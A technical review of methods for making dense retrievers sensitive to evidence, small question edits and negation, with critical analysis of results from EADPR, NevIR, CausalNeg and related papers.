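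One of the results that look most favourable needs caution. In a breakdown of Recall@5 on Natural Questions by question word, "where" questions improve from 58.1% with DPR to 75.7% with EADPR. Across all question words, DPR averages about 60% and EADPR about 70%. The first average is close to DPR's score with in-batch negatives and the second to EADPR's with BM25 negatives, so the breakdown apparently compares models trained on different negatives. If so, most of the large gains come from the BM25 negatives.

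Mean average precision on TriviaQA, which rewards placing all the relevant passages near the top, rose from 27.8% to 37.9% with in-batch negatives. This is higher than the 31.4% for ordinary DPR with BM25 negatives, even though that model had better Recall@k at every cutoff. Both results could occur if the retriever ranked the first relevant passage lower and the others higher, but such a large difference is surprising.

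The *Grey's Anatomy* question shows that the improvement can be partial. DPR's top result was a passage about a businessman killed in a 2003 crash near Oxford, and a passage from the article on the right episode came ninth. After EADPR training, the episode passage moved up to second, but the top result was still about a real crash, Comair Flight 5191.

### Removing one loss term at a time

The researchers also trained retrievers with only some of the terms. These runs used Natural Questions, in-batch negatives, fewer training epochs and a weight of 0.2 for the second and third terms.

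| Training | Recall@1 | Recall@5 | Recall@20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | 32.1% | 59.6% | 76.5% |
| With the copy as a positive only | 28.1% | 56.7% | 75.1% |
| With the copy as a negative only | 30.8% | 58.6% | 76.0% |
| With both | 34.0% | 61.9% | 77.7% |

In one version, either term alone made the retriever worse, and both together made it better. In the 2024 version, each term alone raised Recall@1 by at most 0.3 points, while the two together raised it from 31.8% to 35.4%. Both results support combining the terms, which fits the worked example. Treating the copy only as a positive teaches the retriever that a passage on the right topic is good enough, and treating it only as a negative puts no lower limit on the copy's score.

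The amount of text deleted also mattered. Deleting the whole sentence containing the answer raised Recall@1 from 32.1% to 34.0%, but deleting only the answer string lowered it to 30.3%, and deleting a somewhat longer span around the answer lowered it to 31.5%. The shorter deletions may have hurt because they leave the sentence ungrammatical, so the retriever can detect the edit without considering the question. Another possible reason is that the rest of the sentence still matches the question closely, which makes the edited passage too hard to distinguish from the original.

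### Making scores depend on a document's key passage

EADPR edits passages of about 100 words, where the evidence is a large part of the text. On a web page of several thousand words, the relevant part may have little effect on the vector. *Unsupervised Dense Retrieval with Conterfactual Contrastive Learning* (Chen, Ai and colleagues, 2026; first released in December 2024) adapted the approach to long documents. The goal was for a document's score to change a lot when its key passage changes and little when anything else does. This was partly to defend against people who edit a page to raise its rank without making it more relevant.

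They used 164,190 examples from MS MARCO, each with a query, a relevant document and the passage in it that annotators had marked as relevant. They divided each document into overlapping segments and first tested whether they could identify the key segment from a retriever's scores. The simplest method deletes each segment in turn and records how far the document's score falls.

This method fails when two segments contain the same evidence, because deleting either one leaves the other. Chen and colleagues therefore also used the Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages a segment's effect on the score over the combinations of other segments that could be present. Suppose a document scores 10 with either or both of two such segments, and 4 with neither. Deleting one segment doesn't change the score, but each has a Shapley value of 3, half of the 6-point difference.

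The table gives the MRR@10 for ranking the marked passage among a document's segments.

| How the segments are ranked | DPR | ANCE |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the document's rank after deletion | 0.477 | 0.486 |
| Score of the segment on its own | 0.605 | 0.611 |
| Fall in the document's score after deletion | 0.613 | 0.632 |
| Shapley value | 0.625 | 0.638 |
| Score from a retriever trained on marked passages | 0.703 | 0.725 |

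The Shapley value was only slightly better than simple deletion. An MRR of 0.625 means DPR ranked the marked passage first for at most 62.5% of the queries. Some of the other passages it ranked first may have been equally good but unmarked.

### The objective for long documents

Chen and colleagues then trained DPR and ANCE on edited documents. For each relevant document *d*⁺, they made a milder edit *d*′ and a stronger edit *d*\* to a continuous stretch of text. They also made a version *d*ₐ by replacing 5% of the words throughout the document, choosing the replacements that raised its score most. The loss is

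$$L=L_{\text{rank}}+\alpha\,(L_{\text{neg}}+L_{\text{adv}})+\beta\,L_{\text{pos}}$$

The first term is an ordinary ranking loss. Each of the others rewards the retriever for scoring documents in a certain order:

| Term | Order it rewards |
|---|---|
| *L*ₙₑg | *d*⁺ above *d*′, and *d*′ above *d*\* |
| *L*ₐdᵥ | *d*⁺ above *d*ₐ, and *d*ₐ above *d*\* |
| *L*ₚₒₛ | *d*\* above unrelated documents |

As in EADPR, the edited document ranks between the original and unrelated documents. The new part is the position of *d*ₐ, a document with scattered word changes. It should score above a document that has lost its key passage but below the original, even though the changes were chosen to raise its score.

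The weights *α* and *β* can vary between examples. In one version, *β* is the relevance score of the strongly edited document and *α* is 1 minus that score, so a document that remains relevant after the edit counts more as a positive and less as a negative. The best results came from a third-party method that adjusts the weights during training.

These terms only set the order of scores and don't directly require a score to stay the same when irrelevant text changes. A retriever could satisfy all of them and still respond strongly to changes outside the key passage, so the experiments need to test whether scores become more stable.

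### Small gains in retrieval and better resistance to attacks

Training on the edited documents hardly changed how well the retrievers ranked documents. On MS MARCO, MRR@10 rose from 0.277 to 0.280 for DPR and from 0.315 to 0.317 for ANCE. On TREC Deep Learning 2019, a smaller set with more detailed relevance labels, nDCG@10 rose by 0.001 for DPR and 0.002 for ANCE. None of these differences was statistically significant.

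The retrievers got better at identifying the key passage and at resisting attacks. The table shows results for DPR with different loss terms. The second column gives the MRR@10 for identifying the marked passage by the fall in score after deletion. The other two columns show how much this measure fell under term spamming, which replaces random words in a document with words from the query, and MCARA, a more sophisticated attack designed for dense retrievers.

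| Terms added to the ordinary loss | Key passage | Fall, term spamming | Fall, MCARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.613 | 4.7% | 10.4% |
| Edited document as a positive | 0.598 | 7.1% | 12.1% |
| Edited document as a negative | 0.608 | 5.6% | 11.1% |
| Both of these | 0.625 | 4.5% | 9.8% |
| Scattered word changes only | 0.613 | 4.2% | 9.1% |
| All | 0.628 | 3.7% | 8.0% |

The first four rows show the same pattern as Song and colleagues' 2023 experiment. Using the edited text only as a positive or only as a negative hurt performance, and using it as both helped. The result is more credible because it recurs with another dataset and much longer texts.

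The two parts of the method seem to have different effects. The edits to the key passage accounted for nearly all of the improvement in finding that passage, while the scattered word changes did more to protect against attacks. This difference matters for surface cues because term spamming exploits exact word match. Training on *d*ₐ exposes the retriever to documents whose wording raises their score without adding evidence, and deleting a sentence cannot produce such documents.

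Chen and colleagues also compared their DPR model with earlier defences by measuring how much document retrieval worsened under attack. Under term spamming, their model's MRR@10 fell by 10.1%, compared with 10.7% for PIAT, a form of adversarial training that was the strongest earlier defence, and 13.5% for basic adversarial training. PIAT did better under MCARA, with a fall of 14.8% compared with 16.1% for their model. PIAT trains on examples generated by the attacks themselves, but the new method does not need them.

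These experiments measured document ranking, key-passage ranking and resistance to attacks. They did not include a reader or measure final answers, so they provide no direct evidence about question answering.

### Where each method expects the evidence to be

EADPR and the method for long documents both depend on deleting the right text. EADPR assumes that the evidence is a single sentence and that the answer string identifies it. This often works for short factual questions, but it can fail in two ways. The sentence may contain the answer string by coincidence, as when a date refers to some other event. Or the rest of the passage may still answer the question in different words, in which case training penalises the retriever for scoring a good passage highly, the same false-negative problem that affects mined negatives.

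Song and colleagues acknowledge that relying on exact matches is a limitation. One possible safeguard is to keep only questions with a single evidence sentence, as Fayyaz and colleagues did for their paired tests. This would make the training set smaller and less varied, and would exclude questions whose evidence is spread over several sentences.

Chen and colleagues' method can work without a known answer, but it assumes that the key evidence lies in one continuous stretch of the document. Their preferred segment length, 128, kept 95.8% of the marked passages intact, compared with 51.8% for segments half as long. The method also needs a way to find the key segment, and human labels gave the best results. Labels from GPT-3.5 raised the score for finding DPR's key passages only from 0.613 to 0.619, while human labels raised it to 0.628.

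The researchers also propose using the retriever's own Shapley values, which would need no labels. This could reinforce the biases that the training is meant to correct. If a retriever gives too much weight to the start of a document, deleting the opening will sharply lower the document's score, and the method may mark the opening as the key passage. Training would then make the retriever depend on the opening even more. An independent source of labels avoids this if it does not share the retriever's biases.

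Some newer methods teach the retriever to recognize evidence without training it on passages with the evidence removed. *Beyond Topical Similarity* (2026) describes CERA, which selects hard negatives that are easy to confuse with factual evidence and trains the retriever's attention to focus on the words that carry the evidence. This avoids the gaps that deletion leaves in a text, but it still requires identifying those words for training.

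*EnComp* (2026) uses deletion to train a different part of the system, a model that shortens retrieved passages before they reach the reader. It removes each sentence from a passage in turn and measures how much harder the question becomes to answer. The model learns to predict this increase in difficulty from the full passage, so it does not have to test every deletion when in use. The measurements could also help build training data for retrievers, because a sentence that contains the answer string but whose removal makes little difference is probably not the evidence, or at least not the only evidence.

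## Training and testing on questions changed by a few words

Researchers can also leave the passages alone and change the question. The answer to "Where did the Titanic make its maiden voyage from?" is Southampton, but if "to" replaces "from", the answer is New York. A dense retriever that represents a question mainly by its topic and names will give both questions nearly the same vector, and so retrieve nearly the same passages. That may do no harm here, since a passage about the voyage probably names both ports, but it matters more when the two answers are in different articles. Pairs like these test whether a retriever can distinguish questions that differ by only a few words but have different answers.

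### Collecting minimally edited questions

In *Exploring Contrast Consistency of Open-Domain Question Answering Systems on Minimally Edited Questions*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023) collected 3,343 questions that each differ by a few words from one in the Natural Questions training set, so DPR had already trained on the originals. They prompted the language model InstructGPT to write 2,293 of them (the GPT set), each similar to the original but with a different answer. The other 1,050 came from AmbigQA, a dataset in which annotators had rewritten ambiguous questions as more specific ones.

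The researchers kept an edited question only if it differed from the original by at most three words and had a different answer. The two questions also needed a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 under Contriever, where random pairs of Natural Questions average about 0.30. A separate model filtered out paraphrases. The question word had to stay the same, and the edit could not consist only of adding a word such as "first", "last" or "not", because InstructGPT often produced unanswerable questions that way. Human annotators answered the questions in the GPT set, except where Google's answer box confirmed InstructGPT's answer.

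One pair of questions asks who wrote the music for the national anthem (John Stafford Smith) and who wrote the lyrics (Francis Scott Key). Another asks when Australia stopped using one cent coins (1992) and when it started using them (1966).

For an edited question, DPR retrieved about 70% of the passages it had retrieved for the original. Its Recall@20 was 81.2% on the ordinary Natural Questions test set, 73.2% on the GPT set and 65.6% on the AmbigQA set.

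Some of this decline has little to do with dense retrieval. BM25's Recall@20 fell from 64.5% to 61.7% on the GPT set and to 48.8% on the AmbigQA set, where it lost as many points as DPR did. BM25 is not trained on questions, so familiarity with the originals cannot explain its decline. The edited questions also have fewer accepted answers on average, so a passage has fewer chances to count as correct.

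### A loss on pairs of questions

DPR's contrastive loss compares questions with passages but never compares one question with another. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a second loss, with a weight *λ*:

$$L=L_{\text{question–passage}}+\lambda\,L_{\text{question–question}}$$

The new loss uses the dot product *s* of two question vectors. For each training question *q*, it can use a paraphrase *q*⁺ with the same answer and an edited question *q*⁻ with a different one. The researchers tried three variants. InfoNCE has the same form as DPR's contrastive loss, with the paraphrase as the positive and the edited question and the other questions in the batch as negatives. The triplet loss requires the paraphrase to score higher than the edited question by a margin *α*:

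$$L_{\text{triplet}}=\max\big(0,\ \alpha-s(q,q^+)+s(q,q^-)\big)$$

If the margin is 1, the paraphrase scores 80 and the edited question scores 79.5, the loss is 0.5. Once the gap reaches 1, the loss is zero and the pair no longer affects training. The dot product loss is *s*(*q*, *q*⁻). It pushes the edited question away without using a paraphrase, and it keeps pushing however low the score gets. This may be why it worked best with a small weight, 0.03, compared with 0.5 for InfoNCE.

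The researchers made paraphrases by translating each question into another language and back. They took about 33,000 edited questions from PAQ, a collection of machine-generated questions, using the same filters as for the test sets. Each PAQ question comes with the Wikipedia passage it was generated from, so it can also serve as an ordinary training question.

### Ranking and retrieval results

Zhang and colleagues compared their method with ordinary DPR and two controls. One control added the edited questions to the training data without the new loss, and the other added the same number of random PAQ questions. They trained each version with both BERT-base, which DPR normally uses, and BERT-large.

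The ranking test measures the MRR of the evidence passage among 50 candidates, including 30 BM25 hard negatives and 19 random passages. It covers the 1,854 edited questions with a known evidence passage. The retrieval test uses all edited questions and searches the full Wikipedia collection. In the table, A stands for the AmbigQA set and G for the GPT set.

| Base model | Added to training | MRR, A | MRR, G | Recall@1, A | Recall@1, G | Recall@20, A | Recall@20, G |
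|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Nothing | 0.563 | 0.507 | 28.5% | 31.5% | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| BERT-base | Random questions | 0.557 | 0.524 | 27.5% | 31.8% | 65.8% | 73.8% |
| BERT-base | Edited questions | 0.543 | 0.529 | 25.2% | 31.5% | 62.7% | 72.3% |
| BERT-base | Edited questions and new loss | 0.569 | 0.547 | 29.5% | 32.8% | 66.4% | 74.4% |
| BERT-large | Nothing | 0.569 | 0.515 | 26.8% | 29.2% | 64.0% | 70.7% |
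| BERT-large | Random questions | 0.554 | 0.533 | 26.2% | 31.3% | 64.1% | 72.3% |
| BERT-large | Edited questions | 0.561 | 0.544 | 27.7% | 31.2% | 61.5% | 71.8% |
| BERT-large | Edited questions and new loss | 0.592 | 0.565 | 30.1% | 32.5% | 65.4% | 73.1% |

The new loss gave the best result in every column for both model sizes. Without it, training on the edited questions could make retrieval worse. With BERT-base, Recall@1 on the AmbigQA set fell from 28.5% to 25.2%. Adding the loss raised it to 29.5%, so the benefit came from comparing questions with each other, not just from training on more edited questions.

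However, most of the gains over ordinary DPR are small. The rise from 28.5% to 29.5% is about ten questions. At Recall@20, the new loss beat the random-question control by only 0.6 to 1.3 points. A larger model did not solve the problem either, since ordinary DPR had lower recall on both sets with BERT-large than with BERT-base.

The researchers' method of choosing checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) may also exaggerate these gains. They had no separate development set of edited questions, so they chose each model's checkpoint by its ranking score on the test sets. They did the same for the controls, but the new method also had a loss variant to choose and a weight to tune, and the best variant differed between model sizes and tests. Testing on a new set of edited questions would show how much of the improvement remains.

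On the ordinary Natural Questions test set, the new method did about as well as the best control or slightly better, so making it sensitive to edits apparently did not reduce its ordinary accuracy. The reader also answered somewhat more of the edited questions correctly.

A model that is better at telling questions apart does not always retrieve better passages. The InfoNCE variant was best at placing an original question closer to its paraphrase than to its edited version, but the dot product loss gave the best retrieval results, even though it did not have the lowest overlap between the passages retrieved for the original and edited questions. Pushing question vectors apart helps retrieval only if the edited question's vector moves towards its own evidence.

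### Starting from a different passage

InstructGPT wrote an edited question first, and people then had to find its answer. Paranjape, Lamm and Tenney (2021), in *Retrieval-guided Counterfactual Generation for QA*, started with the answer instead. They gave a training question to REALM, a question-answering system with a dense retriever and a BERT-based reader, and collected the passages for which the reader gave a wrong answer. A language model then wrote a question to match each passage and answer. For "Who is the captain of the Richmond Football Club?", this can produce questions about the captain in an earlier year or the captain of the reserve team.

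The researchers kept a generated question if at least five of six reading models gave the intended answer. For each original question, they then chose the remaining question with the fewest word changes, without setting a maximum. The method needs no human labels beyond the original training data, but about 25% of a manually checked sample was still wrong after filtering.

Two experiments tested the new questions. One retrained only a reader, which received the passage along with the question. The other fine-tuned the whole REALM system, updating both the reader and the retriever's encoders. The table gives exact match scores for the whole system, trained on about 90,000 original questions with or without another 90,000 generated ones.

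| Source of generated questions | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | AmbigQA | SQuAD | TREC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 26.8% | 22.4% | 14.3% | 31.9% |
| The original question's own passage | 37.9% | 27.0% | 23.7% | 15.0% | 32.9% |
| Random passages | 37.5% | 29.9% | 24.1% | 14.6% | 26.9% |
| Retrieved alternative passages | 39.1% | 32.3% | 27.0% | 16.9% | 33.6% |

The retrieved passages gave the best results on all five datasets. On TriviaQA, though, questions about random passages produced more than half of the gain.

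Paranjape and colleagues did not measure retrieval separately, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the retriever. Training on the new questions left exact match on AmbigQA unchanged at 46.8% when the reader was given the passage, but raised exact match by 4.6 points when the system had to find the passage itself. This suggests that retrieval improved, but the two experiments used different readers. Pairing the retrained retriever with the original reader would be a better test.

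The researchers also measured how often the whole system answered a changed question correctly, given that it had answered the original correctly. For pairs of related AmbigQA questions, training on changed questions raised this rate from 13.3% to 28.6%, compared with 20.0% for training on questions about random passages. These figures match simple fractions such as 2/15, 2/7 and 1/5, so they may come from very few pairs. On sets of 1,000 pairs built with the researchers' own method, the rate rose from 25.1% to 31.8% when the edit changed who or what the question was about, and from 11.2% to 19.8% when it changed what was asked about them.

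### Negation

Zhang and colleagues' filters excluded questions made only by adding "not", which can reverse which passage is relevant. *NevIR* (Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme, 2023) introduced a benchmark for such cases, built from 2,556 pairs of passages that differ in a negation. In one pair, the first passage says that stainless steel replaced nickel in coins except in the United States and Canada, and the second says that it did so throughout the Americas. Crowd workers wrote one question for each passage. For this pair, they wrote "What countries did not replace nickel with iron alloys in the 20th century?" and the same question without the negation. They could not use a word that appeared in only one of the two passages, so exact word matching is almost useless for choosing between them.

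A retriever gets credit only if it ranks the passages correctly for both questions. For a dense retriever with question vectors *q*₁ and *q*₂ and passage vectors *p*₁ and *p*₂, this means

$$q_1^{\top}(p_1-p_2)>0\quad\text{and}\quad q_2^{\top}(p_1-p_2)<0$$

If the question vectors are nearly identical, the two products usually have the same sign and the retriever fails. Random ranking would succeed on 25% of pairs. DPR scored 6.8%, and no dense retriever in the original study scored above 12%, which means the retrievers usually preferred the same passage for both questions.

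van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, tested newer models, and Vexler, Idan and colleagues (2026), in *NSFL*, added results for two widely used dense retrievers.

| Model | Type | Both questions correct | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | Dense retriever | 6.8% | Weller and colleagues |
| gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct | Dense retriever | 19.0% | van den Elsen and colleagues |
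| E5-base-v2 | Dense retriever | 19.1% | Vexler and colleagues |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | Dense retriever | 22.6% | van den Elsen and colleagues |
| BGE-Large-v1.5 | Dense retriever | 25.6% | Vexler and colleagues |
| GritLM-7B | Dense retriever | 39.0% | van den Elsen and colleagues |
| jina-reranker-v2 | Cross-encoder | 65.2% | van den Elsen and colleagues |
| o3-mini | Language model ranking both passages | 77.3% | van den Elsen and colleagues |

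Models that process the question and passage together do much better. Size alone does not explain the differences among dense retrievers, since GritLM scored twice as high as another 7-billion-parameter model.

Vexler and colleagues raised BGE-Large's score to 50.8% and E5-base's to 43.8% without retraining. For a negated question, they doubled each passage's score and subtracted its score for the question without the negation, which amplifies whatever small difference the negation makes. NevIR contains both versions of the question, but a search system would have to recognise the negation and write the other version itself.

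*A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (2025) reports that an automatic classifier found no negation in 31 of the 225 pairs in NevIR's validation set. Those pairs may test sensitivity to other small edits instead.

Training on NevIR examples raises scores sharply, but retrievers may learn the pattern of the dataset. Van den Elsen and colleagues raised one dense retriever's NevIR score from 11.1% to about 50% with this training. Its results did not improve on ExcluIR, a benchmark of questions that exclude something, such as which flowers besides tulips grow in the Netherlands. Training on ExcluIR did not improve its NevIR results either. Of the four types of model they tested, only a cross-encoder improved on each benchmark after training on the other.

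More varied examples may transfer better. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 write four kinds of negation for each of about 31,000 sentences, and two versions expressing uncertainty, such as "I will probably go to school". Their contrastive loss treated the uncertain versions as positives and the negated ones as negatives. An encoder trained this way improved from 8.1% to 40.6% on NevIR and from 69.3% to 73.1% on ExcluIR, where chance is 50%. The same starting model reached only 18.1% on NevIR when trained instead on about 80,000 pairs from existing negation datasets. Training of this kind can weaken general retrieval, as the title of *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) indicates.

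Newer retrievers still respond weakly to negation inside long documents. In *Coverage Under Contradiction*, Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to edit documents so that they supported the opposite of a claim. For example, a statement that a child's white blood cell count will return to normal was changed to say that it often remains elevated. When the edit changed less than 2% of the text, Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored the original higher in 58% of pairs and a recent Jina model in 56%, both with very small differences in score. BM25 scored the original higher in 84%.

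BM25 only counts words, so its result does not mean that it understands negation. The original document is also not necessarily the better one, because the queries describe a general topic and the benchmark counts both the claim and its negation as information worth finding. A retriever that ranked the two documents about equally could be doing what the benchmark requires.

The result bears on search-by-answer bias. Qwen3-Embedding-8B nearly always chose the passage with the expected answer when Avigad and colleagues' one-sentence passages differed only in the answer. If it favoured familiar claims as strongly in full documents, it should have chosen the original documents much more often than it did. But Abrishamchian and colleagues did not check which claims the models had already learned. Changing one sentence also affects the vector of a long document less than that of a single sentence.

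## Side effects of training on synthetic negatives

Most of the training methods described so far add edited texts to a retriever's data, and their developers reported little or no loss of ordinary accuracy. Two papers from 2026 found that such data can do harm. In one, a retriever apparently learned to recognise text written by a language model instead of learning what makes a passage relevant. In the other, training on texts with small changes in meaning made encoders worse at general retrieval.

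### Negatives written by a language model

A language model can write hard negatives of a requested kind, including kinds that the collection does not contain. *SyNeg* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) prompted a model for passages that share a positive passage's topic but do not answer the question, then trained a BGE retriever on one such passage per question together with retrieved negatives. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages, the retriever's nDCG@10 (multiplied by 100 here and below) was 75.0, compared with 70.9 after training on retrieved negatives alone.

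In *When Hard Negatives Hurt*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) got worse results from the same kind of prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on about 10,000 training questions from each of four datasets, including mMARCO-zh, a Chinese translation of MS MARCO. Most runs used 15 BM25 negatives per question, and some added three generated ones. The last row of the table shows their own method, CausalNeg, which generates the negatives differently and adds a term to the loss.

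| Negatives | mMARCO-zh | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 66.48 | 54.49 | 76.70 | 53.56 |
| BM25 | 68.82 | 55.88 | 77.15 | 56.75 |
| SyNeg prompt only | 0.00 | 6.82 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| BM25 and SyNeg prompt | 69.31 | 55.39 | 74.33 | 53.16 |
| CausalNeg | 71.78 | 57.23 | 78.17 | 59.02 |

Adding the three SyNeg-style negatives lowered the score on three of the four datasets. On Natural Questions and TriviaQA, the retriever did worse than one trained on random passages.

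Training on generated negatives alone made the retriever almost useless, probably because every positive came from the real collection and every negative from a language model. The retriever could reach a low loss by scoring all real passages highly, and would then rank them almost at random. In-batch negatives would block this shortcut because they are also real passages, but the paper's loss does not include them.

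This may be why Sinha (2025), in *Don't Retrieve, Generate*, found a much smaller decline with a loss that does use in-batch negatives. On ten datasets from BEIR, a collection of retrieval benchmarks from different fields, the retriever averaged 35.9 with BM25 negatives and 31.4 with the best set of generated ones. Sinha suspects a different cause. Many generated passages were so similar to the positives that they may have been relevant themselves.

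### Evidence that the retriever detects the generator

Zhang, Tang and colleagues tested whether generated negatives were recognisable by encoding the texts for 2,000 mMARCO-zh questions with an existing retriever and clustering the vectors. About 24% of the generated negatives fell into clusters that contained only generated negatives. Questions, positives and BM25 negatives formed no such separate clusters. Generic, encyclopedia-like text made up 88.8% of the generated negatives in the separate clusters and 63.8% of the rest. The rest more often described a specific but wrong person, thing or time.

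The researchers also measured each negative's weight during training, which is its share of the denominator in the contrastive loss. At first, a generated negative had 1.34 times the weight of a BM25 negative. Late in training, it had less than 0.5% of that weight. The retriever had learned to reject the generated passages easily, while the BM25 negatives remained difficult.

They argue that the generated negatives nevertheless kept pulling training in the wrong direction, because their gradients were 1.42 times as large as those of BM25 negatives late in training. This is hard to reconcile with the weights. If *w*ᵢ is the weight of negative *i* and *τ* is a constant, its contribution to the gradient is

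$$\frac{w_i}{\tau}\,\nabla\,\text{sim}(q,p_i^-)$$

With such a small weight, the rest of the expression would have to be about 300 times as large for generated negatives as for BM25 negatives to produce the reported ratio, so the ratio probably leaves out the weights. If so, the generated negatives had little influence late in training, and most of the harm happened earlier.

None of these measurements directly shows that the retriever used a passage's origin, since generic text is also easy to reject for its content. A better test would be to have a language model rewrite correct passages and see whether the trained retriever scores the rewrites lower than the originals. Lower scores would be the reverse of the preference for machine-written text that training on MS MARCO tends to produce.

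### Breaking one requirement at a time

CausalNeg's method of writing negatives treats a passage *d* as relevant only if it meets all of the question's information requirements:

$$\text{relevant}(q,d)\iff r_1(d)\wedge r_2(d)\wedge\dots\wedge r_K(d)$$

A good negative fails one requirement and meets the rest. For the question about the water between England and Ireland, a correct passage might have to name a body of water and place it between those two countries. A passage about the English Channel would meet only the first requirement.

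A language model first explains why the positive passage answers the question, divides the explanation into four to eight points and marks the critical ones. For each critical point, it plans two or three changes. It can substitute a similar person or thing, move to a related subject, or break a condition such as a date. In a second step, the model writes one negative for each planned change. It also receives three BM25 negatives, with instructions to rewrite them where possible while keeping their style and flaws.

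With this method, the share of generated negatives in groups of their own fell from 24% to 3%. It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from listing requirements rather than from rewriting real passages. The shortcut remained despite the better writing. A retriever trained only on these negatives scored 34.58 on mMARCO-zh and almost zero on Natural Questions and TriviaQA.

### The entropy term

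The addition to the loss is meant to stop the retriever from giving generated negatives recognisable scores. If *Z* is a negative's origin and *s* is its similarity to the question, the mutual information

$$I(Z;s)=H(Z)-H(Z\mid s)$$

measures how much the score reveals about the origin. *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. To keep this information low, CausalNeg adds the following term:

$$\lambda\left[\sum_{i\in G}\tilde p_i\log\tilde p_i+\Big(P_G-\frac{N_G}{N_G+N_M}\Big)^2\right]$$

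*G* is the set of generated negatives, and *N*_G and *N*_M are the numbers of generated and BM25 negatives. *P*_G is the generated negatives' share of the total negative weight, and the *p̃*ᵢ are their weights relative to each other. With three generated and 15 BM25 negatives, the target share is one sixth. The squared term discourages the retriever from scoring generated negatives far below the others.

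For any one question, the entropy part pulls the scores of the generated negatives together, because entropy is highest when all the weights are equal. It was intended to spread them over a range. With the paper's preferred settings, three generated negatives with a similarity of 0.5 have an entropy of 1.10, while three with similarities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 have an entropy of 0.83. Only the squared part directly ties the generated negatives to the BM25 ones, so it may be responsible for much of the benefit.

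The researchers tested the new writing method and the extra term separately on TriviaQA, where BM25 negatives alone scored 56.75.

| Generated negatives | Ordinary loss | With the extra term |
|---|---|---|
| SyNeg prompt | 53.16 | 57.11 |
| Requirements broken one at a time | 57.61 | 59.02 |

Each change alone offset the harm from SyNeg-style negatives. The extra term helped even when the passages stayed the same, which suggests that rejecting generated passages too easily was part of the problem. However, the experiment removed both parts of the term together, so it cannot show which part matters.

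Ten generated negatives per question raised the score further, to 60.65. The researchers tuned the extra term on TriviaQA, which may exaggerate the gain there, but every setting they tried beat BM25 negatives alone. CausalNeg's average gain across the four datasets was 1.9 points. All of these results come from one small model, tested on the same datasets that supplied its training questions.

### Negation, swapped roles and general retrieval

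Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, studied the effect of teaching encoders to notice small changes in meaning. They fine-tuned four encoders on 100,000 examples from Natural Questions, then trained a second version of each on a mixture in which 19.2% of the examples used a sentence as both the query and the positive, and an edited copy of it as the negative. The edits added or removed a negation, reversed a spatial relation, or swapped roles, as in "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog".

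They tested general retrieval on NanoBEIR, a smaller version of BEIR. The table gives the average nDCG@10.

| Encoder | Natural Questions only | With edited sentences | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM-L6 | 43.9 | 40.1 | −8.7% |
| MiniLM-L12 | 46.7 | 42.4 | −9.2% |
| GTE-Small | 48.1 | 44.2 | −8.1% |
| GTE-ModernBERT-base | 54.3 | 32.4 | −40.3% |

All four encoders got worse, and the decline was much larger than the variation between training runs. They became only partly better at distinguishing edited sentences from the originals. The similarity between original and edited sentences fell clearly for negation and spatial relations. For swapped roles, it fell on average but without a clear separation.

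### The geometric argument

Ralev and colleagues expected this trade-off because of an argument in *Is CLIP ideal?* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2025) about models that represent images and captions as vectors of length 1. Suppose that the vector for a picture of a car and a ball should be close to the vectors for "car" and "ball" and far from those for everything else. If the vectors for all objects add up to roughly zero, the best vector for the picture points in the direction of car + ball.

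Colours add smaller shifts. If "red" shifts the vectors for both objects in the same way, and so does "black", then

$$(\text{car}+\text{red})+(\text{ball}+\text{black})=(\text{car}+\text{black})+(\text{ball}+\text{red})$$

If a vector is the sum of its features, a red car with a black ball gets the same vector as a black car with a red ball. Ralev and colleagues apply this reasoning to sentences, where the same words in different roles would also give the same sum. Making these vectors differ would move them away from the best position for matching topics.

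The proof depends on each vector being exactly at this best position, but retrieval only requires relevant passages to score higher than others. Let *u* be the direction that two sentences share because of their topic, and let *e* be a direction at right angles to it. If their vectors point along *u* + *ae* and *u* − *ae*, their similarities are

$$\text{to the topic: }\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+a^2}}\qquad\text{to each other: }\frac{1-a^2}{1+a^2}$$

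With *a* = 1/3, the similarity between the sentences falls to 0.80, while the similarity of each to the topic is still 0.95. Separating many kinds of edit across millions of passages would be harder, so there may still be a trade-off, but the argument does not show that it must be large.

The experiments give this explanation only weak support. It predicts the loss seen in all four encoders, but the largest loss was in GTE-ModernBERT-base, whose vectors are longer than the others' (768 numbers instead of 384) and so should have more room for both topic and detail. *Dense Retrievers Can Fail on Simple Queries* (2025) reports that encoders of various sizes and training sources often failed to match short phrases to details in image captions. These failures could reflect a limit of single vectors or a weakness in how researchers usually train encoders.

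The training examples suggest another explanation. The positive was always identical to the query, so the edited sentences gave the encoder no practice in matching different wordings of the same meaning, which ordinary retrieval requires. The encoder could do well on them by becoming sensitive to any change of wording. Ralev and colleagues also kept each encoder's training time fixed, so the second versions probably saw fewer examples from Natural Questions.

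### Why other methods reported no such loss

Earlier counterfactual methods differ from this one in the kind of edit, the amount of synthetic data and the choice of test.

| Researchers | Edit | Amount of edited data | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Delete the evidence | One copy per positive passage | Datasets used in training |
| Chen and colleagues | Delete the key passage or replace scattered words | Several versions per document | MS MARCO, also used in training |
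| Zhang and colleagues | Change a few words of a question | About a third of the questions | Natural Questions and edited versions of its questions |
| Ralev and colleagues | Change negation, roles or spatial relations | 19.2% of the examples | NanoBEIR |

The choice of test could explain much of the difference, because the first three groups tested mainly on the kind of data they had trained on and could have missed a loss elsewhere. However, SyNeg-style negatives lowered scores even on the datasets used in training.

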